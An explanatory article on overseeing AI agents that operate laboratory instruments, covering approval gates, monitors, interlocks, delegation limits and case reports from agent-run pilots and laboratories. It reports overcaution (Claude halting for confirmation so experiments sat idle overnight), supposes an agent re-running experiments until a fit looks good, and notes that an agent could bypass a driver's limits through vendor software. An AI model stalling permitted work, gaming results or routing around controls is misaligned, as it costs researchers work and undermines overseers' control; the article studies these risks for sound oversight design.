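# Overseeing AI agents that run laboratory experiments

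## Overseeing AI agents in a laboratory

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. It might search the literature, write a short program, run it, read the output and decide what to do next. When its tools include laboratory instruments, the agent also moves liquids, heats samples and uses up materials. Agents already operate single instruments, and some research groups have let them run most of a laboratory. Overseeing them means setting up the work so that a person or another program notices a harmful or mistaken action in time to prevent it, stop it or at least keep its results from being used.

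Laboratories had robots long before they had AI agents. A liquid handler, a machine that moves measured volumes between containers, can repeat one script for years without choosing anything. According to King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, automation becomes a self-driving laboratory only when software both selects the experiments and interprets them, so that each result helps determine the next experiment. Many self-driving laboratories do this without an agent, using a narrow optimisation algorithm to search a fixed set of conditions. Agents based on large language models are more flexible, and the review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* counts this as a safety concern because a flexible model can come up with actions that nobody anticipated.

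A wet lab is a laboratory for work on physical samples rather than computer analysis. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments for remote subscribers, who send instructions as code. Tobias and Wahab (2025) point out in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* that distance makes oversight harder because a knowledgeable person cannot easily see what is happening to the samples and so is less likely to step in before a mishap.

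### One experiment, from request to result

The Bradford assay is a routine test of how much protein a liquid contains. A dye changes colour as it binds protein, and a plate reader measures how much light each small well of a plastic plate absorbs. The same plate holds calibrants, which are samples of known concentration. A line fitted to their readings converts the readings of the unknown samples into concentrations.

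In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this assay from a typed request a few sentences long. The instructions were to put 10 microlitres of blank, calibrant or blood serum into each well, add 200 microlitres of dye reagent, shake for 30 seconds, wait ten minutes at room temperature, read the absorbance and calculate the protein.

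GPT-5, a language model, turned the text into a structured plan and separated the steps for people from the steps for machines. In this system, people still dilute the samples and fill the reagent reservoirs. The plan is the easiest part of the process for a scientist to check, because it is short and close to what she typed. The plan must also replace vague instructions such as "heat gently" with numbers, because a heating plate needs a specific temperature.

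An ordinary rule-based program then expanded the plan into device commands, such as picking up a tip, drawing liquid or moving the plate. "Read absorbance" becomes 12 commands, and a fourfold wash, which other assays need, becomes 34. Few people will read such a list attentively for every run, so Choi and colleagues had a second language model from a different company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare the request, the plan and the commands, checking for missing steps, wrong values and wrong order. If it had found an error, it would have sent the plan back for another attempt, but the Bradford assay passed the first time. The design leaves the final confirmation to the researcher.

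The machines then took over. In this laboratory, a robot on an overhead frame handles the liquids, a robotic arm carries the plate to the other side of the platform, and a gripper loads it into the reader. A check at this stage has to monitor what physically happens. A camera over the deck, a pressure sensor in the pipette or a person at the bench might catch a tip that drew up no liquid, but a second reading of the code would not.

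The calibrants ran from 5 to 25 micrograms per millilitre, and their readings rose steadily, as they should. The five serum samples came out between 2.2 and 4.5, all below the lowest calibrant, although the researchers had diluted the serum to bring it inside the calibrated range. The paper does not mention the discrepancy. The batches may well differ in the way it reports, but the absolute concentrations depend on extrapolating the calibration line below its lowest point. The check on the commands could not have caught this, because the commands matched the request. Catching it requires a check on the results, which a simple program could do by comparing each value with the calibrated range.

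Choi and colleagues' experiment ends there, and they name feeding the results back as the next thing to build. In a self-driving laboratory, the agent would continue. It might notice the range problem and repeat the assay with less dilution, or it might accept the numbers and design the next experiment around them. This is the last easy opportunity for a reviewer to intervene, because further errors can then build on the first. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for robotic laboratories, describes a smaller loop within this one, in which the outcome of each handling step has to guide the next, because an attempted operation can leave the bench in a state different from the one assumed in the plan.

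### Before, during and after

An agent can be checked before, during or after its work. The usual check before an action is an approval gate, a point at which the action waits until a person permits it. During the work, a monitor, which is a person or program, follows the agent's actions and can raise an alarm or stop them. An audit afterwards uses logs, data and leftover samples.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines all three on a real instrument. The instrument was a liquid chromatography-mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. The agent's task was to find which of 28 small wells on a plate held the most of a particular dye. Before the campaign, the researcher approved its objective, the measurement method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted wells,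 and switched the agent on in a separate step. While the agent ran, software checked each request to the instrument, and the researcher could withdraw permission or press an emergency stop. The system logged every tool call and its result.

In this design, the researcher does not sign off each measurement but approves a delegation limit, which states what the agent may change, consume or decide without asking. Tobias and Wahab want stricter oversight, in which people who know the experiment approve all plans and executable code, and systems prevent any changes afterwards. The choice strongly affects how much human attention an agent needs. In the campaign of Liu and colleagues, the longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. Approving every injection would have required someone to stay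 up during that time.

Liu and colleagues report that the same campaign exposed weak points in the arrangement. About twenty minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the allowance from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went directly into the campaign record without going through the approval step. Nobody used the emergency stop, so the campaign did not test whether it works. The automatic checks refused or deferred 12 of the 465 tool calls in the main project room, for reasons such as a full queue or an instrument already in use.

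An interlock is a mechanism in the device itself that blocks an unsafe action even if the agent attempts it. For example, a centrifuge will not spin with its lid open. An interlock doesn't depend on judging the agent's intentions or on anyone paying attention, but it covers only the dangers its designer foresaw.

Monitors need judgement, and they make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful action that the monitor does not flag, and a false alarm is a harmless action that it does flag. Either rate means little alone, because a monitor can avoid all misses by flagging everything, or all false alarms by flagging nothing.

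An audit of an automated laboratory's results may come only after publication. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) describes the case of A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that reported 41 new compounds in 2023. After the results were published, outside chemists reanalysed the data and disputed the claim that the compounds were new, and the journal later published a correction.

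### Three kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is injury to people or damage to equipment. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) describes accidents ranging from near-misses to catastrophic failures, and in chemistry the main dangers are fires, explosions and toxic emissions. A moving robot arm can also hit somebody.

A second harm is an invalid result or a lost sample, often caused by a silent failure, an error that leaves the equipment running normally. *AEGIS* (2026), which presents a checking system for liquid-handling robots, traces silent failures to two sources. The code can be valid but wrong for the assay, or the robot can fail physically without the failure appearing in its log. In a self-driving laboratory the damage spreads, because the bad data feed the model that proposes the next experiments, and at scale no human can audit every well. *Towards Human-Led,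 Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists drift over time, contamination and sample mix-ups among the things that can ruin a sound plan in biology.

The remaining harm is that someone deliberately makes something dangerous, such as a toxin or a pathogen, or that an agent does so by mistake. Tobias and Wahab treat unintended harm as a matter of safety and deliberate harm as a matter of security. For now, having staff present provides some protection. According to *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, a framework for judging biosecurity risk, employees would probably notice an unfamiliar type of experiment, such as viral rescue (the production of live virus from its genetic material), but this protection may not keep up as laboratories automate further and take on more work.

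A check for one of these harms can miss the others. A run that produces a toxin may have no spills, correct volumes and clean data, so no interlock will trip. A screen for hazardous substances will pass a harmless protein assay even if half the wells received no sample. Liu and colleagues describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical" because they control which requests reach the instrument but do not assess whether the proposed experiment is hazardous. Saying that an agent ran under human oversight is therefore not very informative without saying which harm the overseer was looking for.

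### What is different about physical work

When a software agent damages a file, its supervisor can usually restore an earlier version, but laboratory work often can't be restored this way. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) identifies this change of state as what separates recovery in a laboratory from a retry in software, and it sorts operations into three kinds. Some are repeatable, like looking at a plate again. Some are compensable, which means one can undo them or discard the product and remake it. Others consume the sample permanently. In the Bradford assay, a second reading is easy to take, and a spoiled well can be replaced while serum remains in the tube. But if the command to add dye reports an error after the dye has gone in, sending the command again, as software engineers routinely do, puts a double dose in the well.

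Someone has to look to check whether an agent has added a dye to a container, but looking doesn't always reveal what a container holds. *Words to World* (2026), a benchmark for language models, deliberately reproduces this difficulty in its automated biology laboratory. The model receives camera views but isn't told directly what the containers hold, and after an uncertain operation it must gather new evidence before trying again. A monitor that relies on the same cameras has the same limitation, since liquids such as water and a clear salt solution look alike.

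A clearly bad result may not reveal what went wrong. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) lists the theory, the handling, the instrument, the material and the analysis as possible causes, and the agent's next step depends on which one is at fault. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) separates a valid negative result from an unreliable measurement and from an operational failure such as a blocked line. Software that scores all three as "low yield" learns something false about chemistry, but it will discard real findings if it attributes every disappointing result to the hardware. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* argues that establishing what happened requires an independent physical reference, because a success signal from the robot is not enough.

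Supervision is also harder because mistakes can take time to show. Liu and colleagues report that the agent could flag two wells as probable failed transfers only after the instrument had tried to measure them. With living cells, days or weeks can pass between a mistake and its first visible sign. A monitor that reads commands as they are sent will not detect the mistake in the meantime.

Stopping an agent's work is also slower in a laboratory. Liu and colleagues' emergency stop blocks further requests and keeps the agent from resuming until a person releases the stop, but an operation already in progress stays under the laboratory's own control. A hotplate remains hot after the power goes off, a reaction continues without the software that started it, and an arm that halts halfway may leave an open plate to dry out. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* therefore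 calls for formal safety cases and documented limits wherever robots work unattended, and identifies validating stop functions as part of the risk assessment.

Other features of laboratory work make agents easier to supervise or limit the harm they can do. Laboratory work is slow. Tobias and Wahab cite a mobile robot that performed 688 experiments in eight days, about one every 17 minutes, and a cell-culture robot that needed 111 days to test 143 conditions. A supervisor therefore has far more time between consequential actions than with an agent that edits code. Materials are also limited, so an agent with one plate and thirty injections can waste no more than that. Self-driving laboratories tend to handle small quantities, which limits the size of a fire or toxic release. Tobias and Wahab make an exception for organisms, which can multiply after a small release.

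Human technicians are also less reliable than people worried about agents sometimes assume. They get tired, lose concentration and pipette into the wrong well. Tobias and Wahab think that self-driving laboratories could make laboratory work safer overall for this reason, though they insist on human responsibility for every run. But people who supervise machines have the same weaknesses. Da Silva and colleagues take up Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation that once machines do the routine work, operators have only rare and serious failures to watch for, and they gradually lose the skills needed to deal with them. Seventeen minutes between experiments is plenty of time to intervene, provided that the supervisor is still paying attention and can still recognize a bad experiment.

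## Case reports of agents operating instruments

On 27 August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to find and operate physical devices. The announcement came with accounts from several laboratories and companies that had already tried it on their own instruments. These pilots still needed people, sometimes to make a decision and in one case to carry a plate to a centrifuge. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists*, instead introduces the idea with a "no humans necessary" laboratory whose microscopes search for molecules at all hours.

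One partner, the quantum computer maker QuEra, published its own full account, *Holding the Light* (2026). Much of the detail about the other pilots comes second-hand, from two commentaries on the partners' accounts: noze's *Model Hardware Standard* and *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog essay drafted with help from ChatGPT.

### How the standard works

Instruments from different manufacturers usually come with different software, and Anthropic estimates that a laboratory needs weeks or months to connect them. The standard, which began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, gives each device a driver, which is software that translates between a computer and the device. Every driver accepts the same basic commands. A read command gets a value, such as the current temperature, and a write command sets one.

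An agent also needs information that it can't get from the commands, such as the weight of a robot arm. The instrument's owner can type this information into the driver in plain language or give it to an agent that interviews her about the equipment. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device measures, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives limits on a robot arm's speed and angles as examples.

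The reference file informs the agent of a limit, and the driver enforces it. According to QuEra, the standard applies a device's declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. This covers only the limits that the owner foresaw and declared. The driver can also block only the commands that pass through it, so an agent that can open the manufacturer's own program on the same computer might bypass it.

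*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* warns against letting an agent freely run any operation labelled "read" and requiring permission only for those labelled "write", because some measurements use up material or expose a specimen. Looking up a temperature the instrument already records is harmless, but starting a new measurement may not be, even if the driver calls both "read".

Agents can send commands through the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect language models to tools), a command line or code files. Code files are for work that lasts a long time or moves faster than the model can reason. The agent chains driver commands into a program, which the devices run without the model thinking about each step. Anthropic describes Claude nudging a laser, checking on a camera how the beam had moved, and repeating this until it could write a script that aligned the laser with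 a single command. A person can read such a script before it runs, unlike decisions an agent has yet to make, but the script will respond only to the problems it checks for.

Laboratories already had common standards for connecting instruments. Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other*, which relays reporting by *Nature*, says the new standard, unlike the older SiLA standard, is designed for AI agents. According to noze, the difference is that the device description is meant for a model to read and includes the physical constraints. As of 29 August, however, noze found no public specification, no test suite for checking that a driver complies, and no written security model, so outsiders couldn't examine how the limits work. Some of this may have to change in Europe because, according to The Next Web, the Machinery Regulation starts to cover AI-based safety functions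 there on 20 January 2027.

### Bubbles at Genentech

The biotechnology company Genentech tried the standard on the BCA assay, which, like the Bradford assay, measures the total protein in a sample. As noze recounts, Claude had to find good pipetting speeds for water and for a solution of bovine serum albumin, a common laboratory protein. It compared its transfers with those an expert had made on the same plate and settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution. Genentech's automation specialists considered both values reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a tip or misdetected the liquid.

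Claude did worse with bubbles. Viscous solutions foam easily, and bubbles change the volume that the pipette draws, interfere with the sensor that finds the liquid's surface and spoil the optical reading. When a bubble caused an error, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid further and made more bubbles. The researchers had to explain that the error had a physical cause and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson went into a set of reusable instructions for handling liquids.

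In this pilot, the agent chose the speeds and the response to each error, while people diagnosed the problem. The device limits did not help with the bubbles, because a retry in a foaming well can stay within every permitted speed and volume. A cap on attempts per well would have helped by stopping the agent after, say, two failures and sending the problem to a person. Whoever set the cap would not have needed to foresee bubbles.

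Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight, because Claude learns about the physical world through text and images. According to Mint, the chief executive of Tetsuwan Scientific, another of the partners, told *Nature* that pipetting depends on the viscosity of the liquid, the speed at which the robot draws it up and the position of the pipette. QuEra's team ran into the same weakness with lasers, according to noze, when Claude could not diagnose hardware faults. A supervisor who knew only the software would have had trouble helping in either laboratory.

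### Six blocked faults and a discarded plate

At Carnegie Mellon University, researchers connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras across three computers. Noze reports that writing the drivers and coordination software took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor installation. Mint, citing the researchers Jose Lugo-Martinez and Sina Barazandeh, reports a larger reduction in setup time, from months to a few hours.

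Before the experiment, the team deliberately created six faults: it removed a plate, rotated a plate, made the reader busy, disconnected a camera, made a device unreachable and activated an emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. Noze calls this the only published evidence on safe behaviour from the pilots and notes that the sample is small. If the faults were a random sample of everything that can go wrong, a system that stops only two thirds of faults would still have about a 9% chance of stopping all six. They were also faults that a check can find before the run starts. The test did not include other kinds of problem, such as a tip that draws up no liquid halfway through a run or a badly designed experiment.

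Working without human input, the agent then measured a dose-response curve, which shows how an effect changes with the concentration of a substance. The team used a coloured dye in place of a drug, so the test involved nothing valuable or dangerous. The first plate went up to 200 micrograms per millilitre, but the readings saturated at high concentrations, so the signal no longer rose in proportion to the amount of dye. The curve fitted the data poorly, with an R² below 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). The agent rejected the result, discarded the plate and repeated the experiment on a fresh one with a top concentration of 100, and it accepted the second curve.

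The agent acted within its instructions. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that the researchers had designed the workflow so that the agent would evaluate the curve and decide whether to adjust the range. An expert would probably have made the same choice. The essay criticizes the published account for not explaining how the team set the limits of this freedom, including what else the agent could have changed and how much material it could have used.

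### Delegation limits

The essay divides the agent's freedom at Carnegie Mellon into three permissions: to judge whether a result is good enough, to use up a fresh plate, and to change an experimental parameter. A laboratory can grant any of these without the others, and each could lead to different damage, so a delegation limit should address each one explicitly.

A wrong judgement does little harm if the data are kept, since a person can look at the rejected curve and disagree. It is more dangerous when the agent can also repeat the experiment. An agent that repeats a noisy measurement until R² exceeds 0.9 will eventually get a good fit by luck, and that run will look excellent when viewed alone. This is not a serious worry with the Carnegie Mellon agent, which repeated its experiment once and had a plausible physical reason, but it would be if the agent could repeat experiments without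 limit. A good fit also doesn't prove that the concentrations were right, because a consistent dilution error can still produce a smooth curve.

An agent's permission to use up material depends on what the material is. A plate of dye is cheap, but a plate holding the last of a patient's tissue sample is irreplaceable. The limit can often be a number, like the injection allowance in Liu and colleagues' campaign, which software can enforce without interpreting the experiment.

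Changing a parameter can change the question that the experiment answers. After the agent halved the top concentration, the accepted curve did not cover doses between 100 and 200. That is fine for a demonstration with dye, but in a study comparing two drugs, the same change could leave one drug tested over a wider range than the other. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* makes the general point that an agent can alter a comparison group or invalidate a planned analysis while the machine stays within its declared operating range.

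For the Carnegie Mellon experiment, a delegation limit could let the agent reject any curve with an R² below 0.9, use one more plate and lower the top concentration to no less than 50. It could also require the agent to keep the data from every rejected plate and to ask before doing anything else. A program could enforce nearly all of this by counting plates and comparing numbers. The researchers would still have to decide in advance which changes would affect the meaning of the result, which is the difficult part.

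A pilot at the University of Washington gave an agent much less freedom. Zihao Song, a doctoral student, used the standard with qPCR, a technique that copies a target DNA sequence through cycles of heating and cooling and measures the DNA as it accumulates. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that the agent watches the growth curve, identifies the pattern and asks the researcher whether to stop. It halts the reaction and brings the instrument to 4 °C only if the researcher agrees. Anthropic's one-sentence summary of the project omits this question and describes an agent-supervised reaction that "halts the procedure at the right moment", so someone who read only the summary could reasonably conclude that the agent decides alone.

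Song's arrangement saves the researcher from watching the curve, but she still has to be available. Unless the instrument pauses until she answers, the reaction continues and the right moment to act passes. Any system that asks a person for a decision about a running process therefore needs a rule for what happens when nobody replies. Stopping at a fixed cycle might be the safer default for qPCR, but stopping a culture of living cells could do more damage than letting it continue.

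Hardware limits can protect an experiment as well as a machine if someone sets them with the sample in mind. At Janelia, the neuroscientist Virginie Ruetten uses the standard for zebrafish imaging on a microscope rig that, according to noze, previously required launching seven programs in a fixed order. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* cites her statement that the device limits prevent an agent from accidentally bleaching a sample with too much laser power. A power limit does help protect the sample, but bleaching also depends on how long the light stays on, so the limit would have to come with a cap on total exposure.

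### Writing a script and running it

QuEra's quantum computers use lasers that must stay at extremely precise frequencies. Feedback systems hold, or "lock", each laser at its frequency. A strong enough disturbance breaks the lock. Worse, the laser can settle at a wrong frequency and still appear locked. Restoring the correct lock used to take an expert 5 to 10 minutes, sometimes after a drive to the laboratory at night.

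QuEra's engineers had written a recovery script that, according to noze, followed the steps of a human expert, took about 150 seconds per attempt and succeeded 58% of the time. QuEra then gave the problem to Claude on a test system and let it control roughly $0.7 million of hardware within limits set by people. Noze describes a cycle of four roles, each filled by a fresh instance of Claude. The first proposed an improvement, the second wrote it into the script, the third ran the script on the real laser and the fourth read the log and decided what to change. The cycle ran hundreds of times overnight without anyone present.

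The product was a fixed program that reads the instruments, identifies the kind of disturbance and chooses a response. It reports success only if one signal confirms the lock and a wavelength reading, used as an independent physical reference, matches the target. In QuEra's final test, the program recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%), with 100 trials for each of seven kinds of disturbance. Recovery took 0.9 to 14 seconds.

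No language model took part in those 700 trials. QuEra emphasises the distinction between the agent that developed the program and the program that now runs on the bench. Autonomy in development means that the agent tries actions on real equipment and chooses what to try next, while autonomy in operation means that the finished system works without a person. The 99.3% figure measures only the finished program, so a laboratory that wants to leave Claude in control of a laser would need to measure separately how often Claude makes bad decisions.

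This way of working has a large advantage for oversight, because engineers can read a fixed program, test it repeatedly and keep the exact version that passed. Noze sees the same pattern in the other pilots and considers it the most solid part of the results. But the supervision then has to happen mostly during development, where it is harder to assess. QuEra writes that people set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof. It credits the laser specialist Evgeny Ostroumov with stopping the agent more than once from pursuing ideas that looked right but weren't. Since the agent worked through the night, much of the review must have happened after the actions it covered.

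The five failed trials are more reassuring than one would expect from the failure rate alone. In each one, the program correctly did not report success, and the laser was back on target before the next trial. All five had the same cause, which QuEra attributes to the condition of the rig. The failure rate in routine use therefore depends on how often that condition occurs. The test can't measure this because it used seven artificial disturbances equally often. The laser also lost its proper frequency spontaneously 43 times during the pilot, and the program recovered it every time. These events are closer to routine use, but there are so few that a program that fails 5% of the time would still have about an 11% chance of handling all 43.

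QuEra also had the agent tune the lock, a task in which the agent remains in the loop. It adjusted twelve interacting settings and measured the noise after each change. None of the roughly 12,500 evaluations made the laser jump to a wrong frequency, and whenever a setting broke the lock, the system detected it and went back. The tuned laser then ran for about 19 hours without losing its lock, compared with about 30 losses expected at the earlier rate of 1.6 per hour.

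Bad settings do little harm when tuning a laser, because each one wastes only a few seconds and no sample. As an independent check, according to noze, a specialist retuned the laser by his usual method without seeing the agent's result, and both versions were then measured on a separate instrument. QuEra reports that the two were equally good over most of the range, but the separate measurement showed that the specialist had missed a resonance that the usual instruments don't show. The agent's version suppressed this resonance about a thousandfold.

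Noze and *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* both report a problem with the pilot that QuEra's own article doesn't mention. Claude often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky, and some experiments sat idle all night because nobody was there to answer. QuEra's team reportedly preferred this to an agent with too little caution. The essay agrees, and describes an approval requirement as a functioning control when it blocks the action until a person answers.

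Letting the agent decide when to ask is a weaker control than an approval gate. Claude halted before actions it recognised as risky, but the Genentech run shows that an agent may fail to recognise a physical problem. With a delegation limit agreed before the run, as in the campaign of Liu and colleagues, fewer nights would be lost to halts, and the driver could block actions outside the limit whether or not the agent asked.

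QuEra and Anthropic give different figures for parts of this work. QuEra says its engineers spent two to three weeks on the original script. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that Anthropic's account gives several months, which makes the agent's overnight progress look more dramatic. For the tuning, QuEra reports that noise in the laser's frequency fell by a factor of five, while Anthropic reports a factor of about ten. These two figures probably differ because they come from different measurements. According to noze, the tenfold figure is a drop from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts in the error signal that the agent was trying to minimise. An optimiser often improves the quantity it targets more than related quantities, so the fivefold figure is more useful for judging the laser.

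### Evaporation and a walk to the centrifuge

Tetsuwan makes ResearchOS, software that turns experiments described in ordinary language into code for laboratory machines. To help the software better predict how precisely a robot pipettes, the company ran 9,143 dispenses, using earlier results to guide later tests. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that about a third of the variation in the data came from liquid evaporating from wells near the edge of the plate, not from pipetting.

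Tetsuwan's staff knew about edge evaporation, but its size surprised them. They corrected for it and for other distortions by filling the wells to a constant volume beforehand, excluding bubbles from the measurements and randomising the dispensing order. Without randomisation, a slow change during the run can look like a difference between the liquids. The company says most of the effort went into designing the experiment.

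The device limits could not have caught the evaporation, because it can happen while every machine works correctly. A person who approved every dispense would probably have missed it too, since each dispense can look correct on its own. The problem became visible only when the team analysed the data together. An oversight plan that assigns people only to approving actions would leave nobody to analyse the data.

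Another part of the Tetsuwan pilot used qPCR to study pollution in a California creek. A camera found bubbles in a tube of reagents, and the system looked for equipment that could remove them. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* describes Anthropic's account, in which the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. Tetsuwan's account adds that the system messaged a human operator, who carried the plate to the centrifuge and back. The two accounts are compatible, but only Tetsuwan's shows that the recovery required a person in the laboratory.

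The operator's role was also unusual because she carried out a remedy that the software had chosen. She could have noticed something wrong with the plate while holding it, but no one had assigned her to check the decision. Her presence alone is therefore weak evidence of human oversight.

The published results for the pipetting model also disagree. Tetsuwan reports that its model predicted precision better than the manufacturer's datasheet in 33 of 45 test sessions, with a p-value of about 0.003. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if both sources were equally good. Anthropic reports 31 of 45 and a p-value of about 0.001. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* found that Tetsuwan's two numbers are consistent but Anthropic's are not, since 31 wins would give a p-value of about 0.016, or 0.008 for a one-sided test. Both accounts put the improvement over the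 datasheet at about 12%. The error suggests that nobody checked Anthropic's summary against the original analysis, but it doesn't suggest dishonesty.

### What volunteer pilots leave unknown

Case reports can show that something is possible. One agent retrying in a foaming well is enough to establish that agents can make this mistake, but estimating a failure rate requires a count of all runs, including the uneventful and unsuccessful ones. The partners chose to take part, had early access to a product that Anthropic wanted to present, and decided which experiments to describe. A laboratory that gave up after a frustrating week would have had little reason to write about it.

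The partners were more candid than this would suggest. Genentech described its agent's mistake and Tetsuwan described its distorted data, though both disclosures could reflect badly on the companies. But their accounts don't give a rate for either problem, so readers can't tell whether an agent mishandles bubbles in one run out of ten or one out of a thousand, or how often a researcher has to step in.

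*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* calls for reports that include every trial and exclusion, the types of failure and the amount of human help each one needed. It also calls for separate tests of rejected commands, conflicting actions, outdated information about the equipment and revoked access. It says the fair comparison is with the laboratory's existing way of working, including its delays and failures, rather than with a perfect technician. Anthropic plans to develop more safety evaluations with its partners and to publish findings when it releases the standard openly.

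Before using an agent routinely, a laboratory might want 95% confidence that it ruins fewer than one run in a thousand. That requires about 3,000 representative runs even if none of them fails, and someone has to check each run well enough to notice a silent failure.

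## Case reports of whole laboratories run by agents

Some groups have gone beyond pilots on one instrument and let software plan experiments, run them across many instruments and interpret the results. AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, does this with a team of agents. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks did it with GPT-5 and a cloud laboratory, and A-Lab in Berkeley did it earlier with more specialised software. People still did a lot of work in all three, but much of it was skilled labour rather than supervision.

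### Six agents and a typed request

AutoDNA, described in *Nature* in November 2026, runs experiments on DNA and RNA. An earlier preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), explains how the system divides the work among its agents. A planning agent takes the typed request, drafts a procedure and coordinates the others. One agent searches the literature for methods, another rules out procedures that need reagents the laboratory doesn't have, and a third suggests explanations when a result falls short. A fourth writes the code that controls the machines, and a fifth schedules and runs that code and reports the results to the planner, which decides whether to try again.

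The agent that writes the code works from lists of functions it extracted from each instrument's manual. For example, a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, has one function for setting the temperature and one for starting the run. Without these lists, the agent produced only vague pseudocode. The lists also let it check its own drafts. In its code for a test that detects a DNA sequence by fluorescence, it found that it had left out a transfer of reagents, so the machines would have heated and measured empty wells. It also added a command to close the tubes, which wasn't in the request.

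In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) reports that AutoDNA runs the generated code in a simulation before any instrument moves. His example of a mistake is trying to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. A simulation can catch this kind of mistake because the error is in the order of the commands. It is much less useful against a weak enzyme or a clump of beads, unless the simulation includes them.

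### The four demonstrations

Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) lists four demonstrations from the *Nature* paper, run on a platform that can operate more than 20 types of equipment. AutoDNA matched expert-optimised yields when making DNA with enzymes, ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster, stored a sentence in DNA and read it back exactly, and identified a cancer mutation, KRAS G13D, that clinicians had already detected.

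According to the preprint, the agents raised the yield of each DNA letter added during synthesis from 93% to 98% by changing the washing buffer, adding a detergent and increasing the concentrations of several ingredients. They then tried to shorten the reaction but stopped when the yield slipped. Sequencing showed that the main remaining error was missing letters, at about 2.4%, which Wu and colleagues tentatively attribute to clumping of the magnetic beads that hold the strands.

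For the storage demonstration, AutoDNA encoded a 46-byte quotation in 78 short DNA strands, made them, sequenced them and recovered the text exactly. This took 162.9 hours, 25 instruments and 9,365 hardware steps. The exact recovery doesn't mean that every step worked, because sequencing reads many copies of each strand and the encoding included an error-correction letter. Redundant designs like this can hide physical errors from anyone who checks only the final output.

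The preprint differs from accounts of the published version. It has no cancer demonstration, and its medical example is the fluorescence test, in which AutoDNA and a manual run agreed on which of eight samples were positive. It reports a speed-up of 3.6 times rather than 3.2, achieved by merging similar procedures for a single user. When three users submitted unrelated experiments, the total time fell from 472.7 minutes to 303.9, a speed-up of only about 1.6 times.

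The accounts also differ on how much humans helped. Wu and colleagues write that the storage run needed no manual intervention except refilling reagents. Turner, describing the *Nature* paper, reports that staff had to deal with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Staff had also built and configured the laboratory and prepared the reagents. Both accounts can be true, since the failures may have happened in other runs, but someone who read only the preprint would underestimate how much the laboratory depended on its staff.

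Serving several users at once complicates supervision. In the three-user test, the scheduling agent found that one procedure needed a heater that another was already using. It paused the program, the code-writing agent rewrote it to use a thermal cycler instead, and the run continued. The substitution was sensible, but approval of the original code would not have covered the version that ran. The scheduler can also combine procedures so that they share a single movement of a multichannel pipette. A fault in that movement, or an emergency stop, could then affect otherwise unrelated experiments.

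### The dispute over AutoDNA's oversight

The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks told *Nature*'s news reporter Heidi Ledford, whom Turner quotes, that AutoDNA may not have enough human oversight. Once the operation is set up, Lucks said, "you're not in the loop" and "can't keep track of it". Haibo Chen, a co-author of the AutoDNA paper, answered that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps at which a person authorises the work and the ability to monitor and pause experiments in progress. This doesn't do much to rebut Lucks, because Chen describes controls the laboratory would need, not controls that kept people informed during the demonstrations.

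Lucks is clearly right about individual steps, since the storage run averaged one hardware step every 63 seconds for nearly seven days and no one could review them all. But a supervisor doesn't need to review every step to follow the experiment. Improving the synthesis took only five further rounds, each based on a hypothesis stated in ordinary language, such as that a higher enzyme concentration would help. A biochemist could approve each one in minutes. Pausing the programs also looks feasible, since the scheduler already pauses them when instruments conflict.

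Deciding who should give the approval is harder. Wu and colleagues designed AutoDNA for people who are not specialists, so the person who typed the request may be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one. If she also approves the plan, the approval step does little except add a delay. The laboratory would need an expert who is responsible for other people's experiments, and a rule for which later changes, like the swapped heater, require that expert's approval again.

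James Zou raised a separate concern in a commentary that accompanied the paper. Turner quotes him as writing that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and that laboratories should screen proposed experiments before conducting them. AutoDNA's simulation checks whether the machines can carry out a procedure, but not whether the procedure should be run. A good simulation even helps a harmful procedure succeed, because it removes mistakes that would have ruined it.

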